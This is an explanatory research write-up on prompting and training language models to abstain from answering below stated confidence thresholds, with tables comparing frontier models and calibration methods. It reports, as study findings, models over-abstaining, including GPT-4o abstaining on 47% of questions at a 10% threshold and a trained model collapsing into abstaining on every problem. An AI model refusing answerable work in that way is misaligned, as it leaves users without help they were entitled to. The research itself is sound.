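When abstaining earns *t*, a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, the gain over always abstaining is

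coverage × (accuracy − *t*).

| Threshold | Answered: "I abstain" line / program | Accuracy: line / program | Gain over always abstaining: line / program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.025 / 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.008 / 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / 0.001 |

With the line, the models answered about the same share of questions at every threshold. The program answered fewer as the threshold rose, as its design requires. Its advantage over the models was clear at 50%, uncertain at 75% and tiny at 90%. At 50%, most of the advantage probably came from answering more questions rather than from choosing better which ones to answer.

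These results overstate the program's performance, because Moon recalibrated it on answers to the same set of questions. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored 0.066 lower than it would have by always abstaining. The formula above implies that only about half of those answers were right. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the program abstained too often, but it still beat the "I abstain" line by 0.104 at the 50% threshold, with no clear difference at 75%.

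The failure occurs because a raw value that corresponded to 80% accuracy on popular trivia may correspond to 50% on obscure facts. A clinic that wanted to control an assistant this way would need graded answers to questions about its own table, though it might not need many. In a related test on OLMo 3, at 75%, the program scored lower than always abstaining when it was given 100 graded answers and higher when it was given 200.

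### Larger models respond, but not enough

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested, all from 2025, reacted to the stated rule by abstaining more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. The table gives their average scores per question without a consistency check. Moon quotes the last two columns from the *Nature* article.

| Model | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 3, stated | Penalty 9, stated |
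|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating a penalty of 1 improved every model's score, by 0.03 to 0.20 points. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Gemini's score of −1.50 with a penalty of 9 means it answered at least a sixth of the questions wrongly (1.50/9), even though it was told to answer only if it was 90% likely to be right.

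An instruction that sets no threshold can have a much larger effect. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini never to abstain, the share of the same questions it left unanswered fell to 1.5%, from 63.2% with no rule stated. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

We can't tell from a negative score alone whether a model responds to the threshold. On 200 similar questions, the final OLMo 3 model scored −0.36 at a penalty of 3, close to GPT-5's −0.31. It abstained on 88% of the questions and got all 24 of its answers wrong. It did not abstain more often when the penalty was 9.

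Results from other experiments differ on how much the stakes matter. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) introduces RiskEval, a test with stated penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. The matching confidence thresholds for answering run from 9% to 99%, so a compliant model should go from answering almost anything to answering almost nothing. Neither the models' confidence nor their decisions to abstain changed significantly with the penalty. At high penalties, the models lost far more points than they would have if a program had decided when to abstain by applying the threshold to their stated confidence.

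Moon describes three related studies, two of which found that telling models how they would be scored had some effect. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told models the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have earned the most points. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. In *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) also found that large models abstained more when the confidence threshold for answering was higher. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%, where it should have abstained only if it thought its answer was almost certainly wrong.

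In the third study, *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining and the penalty for errors separately, and the reward had a much larger effect. This appears to conflict with Moon's result, because the threshold in Moon's prompts is itself a reward for abstaining. Moon's suggested explanation is that models respond to whether abstaining earns a reward but respond little to the size of that reward.

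Differences in model size, questions and wording may each account for part of the disagreement between the studies. Whether a prompt states a penalty or a reward is probably not the main cause, since Kalai and colleagues tried both on a small scale and got similar results.

### Training models to hold back

Developers could also train a model to follow a threshold. Moon trained the final OLMo 3 model to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, a value it hadn't seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered steadily less as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 75%, the two versions answered 1% and about 5% of questions, but both answered about 93% when "Keep your reply to a few words" was added before the question.

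In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded abstention during training but did not give the reward as a number in the prompt. A right answer earned 1, an abstention *c* and a wrong answer 0, for five values of *c* from 0 to 0.8. The prompt included a different instruction for each value. The instruction for the lowest value was to be "very optimistic" and always attempt an answer, and the one for the highest was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." These prompts are closer to what a person might write than to a rubric that states the scores.

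Standard training methods often failed with this reward. In one run with *c* at 0.4, a small model learned to abstain on every problem and never recovered. The reason is that reinforcement learning learns from differences between outcomes. Once a model almost always abstains, it almost never sees a right answer that would pull it back. Arora and colleagues instead maximised

(1 − *c*) log *p*ₛ + *c* log(1 − *p*ₑ),

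where *p*ₛ is the probability of a right answer and *p*ₑ the probability of a wrong one. As *p*ₛ approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so giving up completely is never attractive.

With the most cautious prompt, the model trained by Arora and colleagues gave wrong answers to 8.9% of problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest, compared with 79.1% for a model trained only to succeed. Its share of right answers was only 3.1 percentage points lower. This is far better control than any prompt achieved in Moon's tests. However, Arora and colleagues tested the model with the same five sentences they had trained it on, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to a new one.

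Arora and colleagues also tested the model, which they had trained only on mathematics, on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 3,678 were unanswerable. Its average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 with the second-boldest prompt to 0.677 with the most cautious one. An ordinary Qwen3 model of similar size scored 0.590. This is encouraging but modest evidence of transfer. A program that refused everything would score about 0.62 on the pooled prompts, though the published figures are averages over 20 datasets, so the comparison is inexact. The test also counts abstaining on an answerable problem as a mistake, even when the model can't solve it, although they had trained it to abstain in such cases.

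### Do stated thresholds reflect real use?

The clinic's manager would never write "abstain if your probability of being correct is below 75%". A model that follows such an instruction perfectly may still invent reasons for missed appointments when the manager asks without including it. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are more realistic in this respect. They add that a closed test, unlike an open one, could measure whether a model can judge from the context how serious an error would be.

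They argue that a score is ambiguous unless the rule is stated, because people disagree about how heavily to penalize errors. If a benchmark deducts an undisclosed 3 points for each error, a model designed for a deduction of 1 may lose to a more cautious model whose judgement is no better. The result then depends on which developer happened to assume the right penalty.

Both arguments are sound, because open and closed tests measure different things. Hospitals that write standing instructions for their assistant need to know whether people can control a model's caution, which an open test measures, while everyone else needs to know the model's default caution, which a closed test measures. A benchmark can run the same questions both ways and publish the closed results at several penalties, so that readers can choose the one that fits their use. It could also state the stakes as people do,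 for instance by mentioning that the figures will go into a report to the clinic's board.

The exact threshold matters less for unsupported questions graded against the records, because a model that detects the missing data should abstain at any threshold above zero. For those questions, it helps to tell the model that the answer must come from the records and that reporting a gap earns credit.

### What to report besides the abstention rate

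Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as the "I abstain" line showed. This, along with the problems of wording and grading, suggests that an evaluation with a stated scoring rule should report the following results.

| Result to publish | Problem it would reveal |
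|---|---|
| Abstention rate with no rule and at three or more thresholds | The model abstains because of the wording and ignores the number |
| Share of questions declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one | Decisions are inconsistent even if the totals look sensible |
| Accuracy of the answers given, against a simple confidence signal with the same coverage | The model abstains often enough but on the wrong questions |
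| Abstention on supported and unsupported questions separately | The model refuses everything alike |
| Results for at least one paraphrase | The behaviour depends on a particular phrase |
| How the grader recognises abstentions, and the result with a second grader | Undeclared abstentions count as answers |

The prompt should also allow the replies that the benchmark rewards. Moon's line permits only an answer or "I abstain", which suits trivia but would rule out the qualified answer to the clinic's question.
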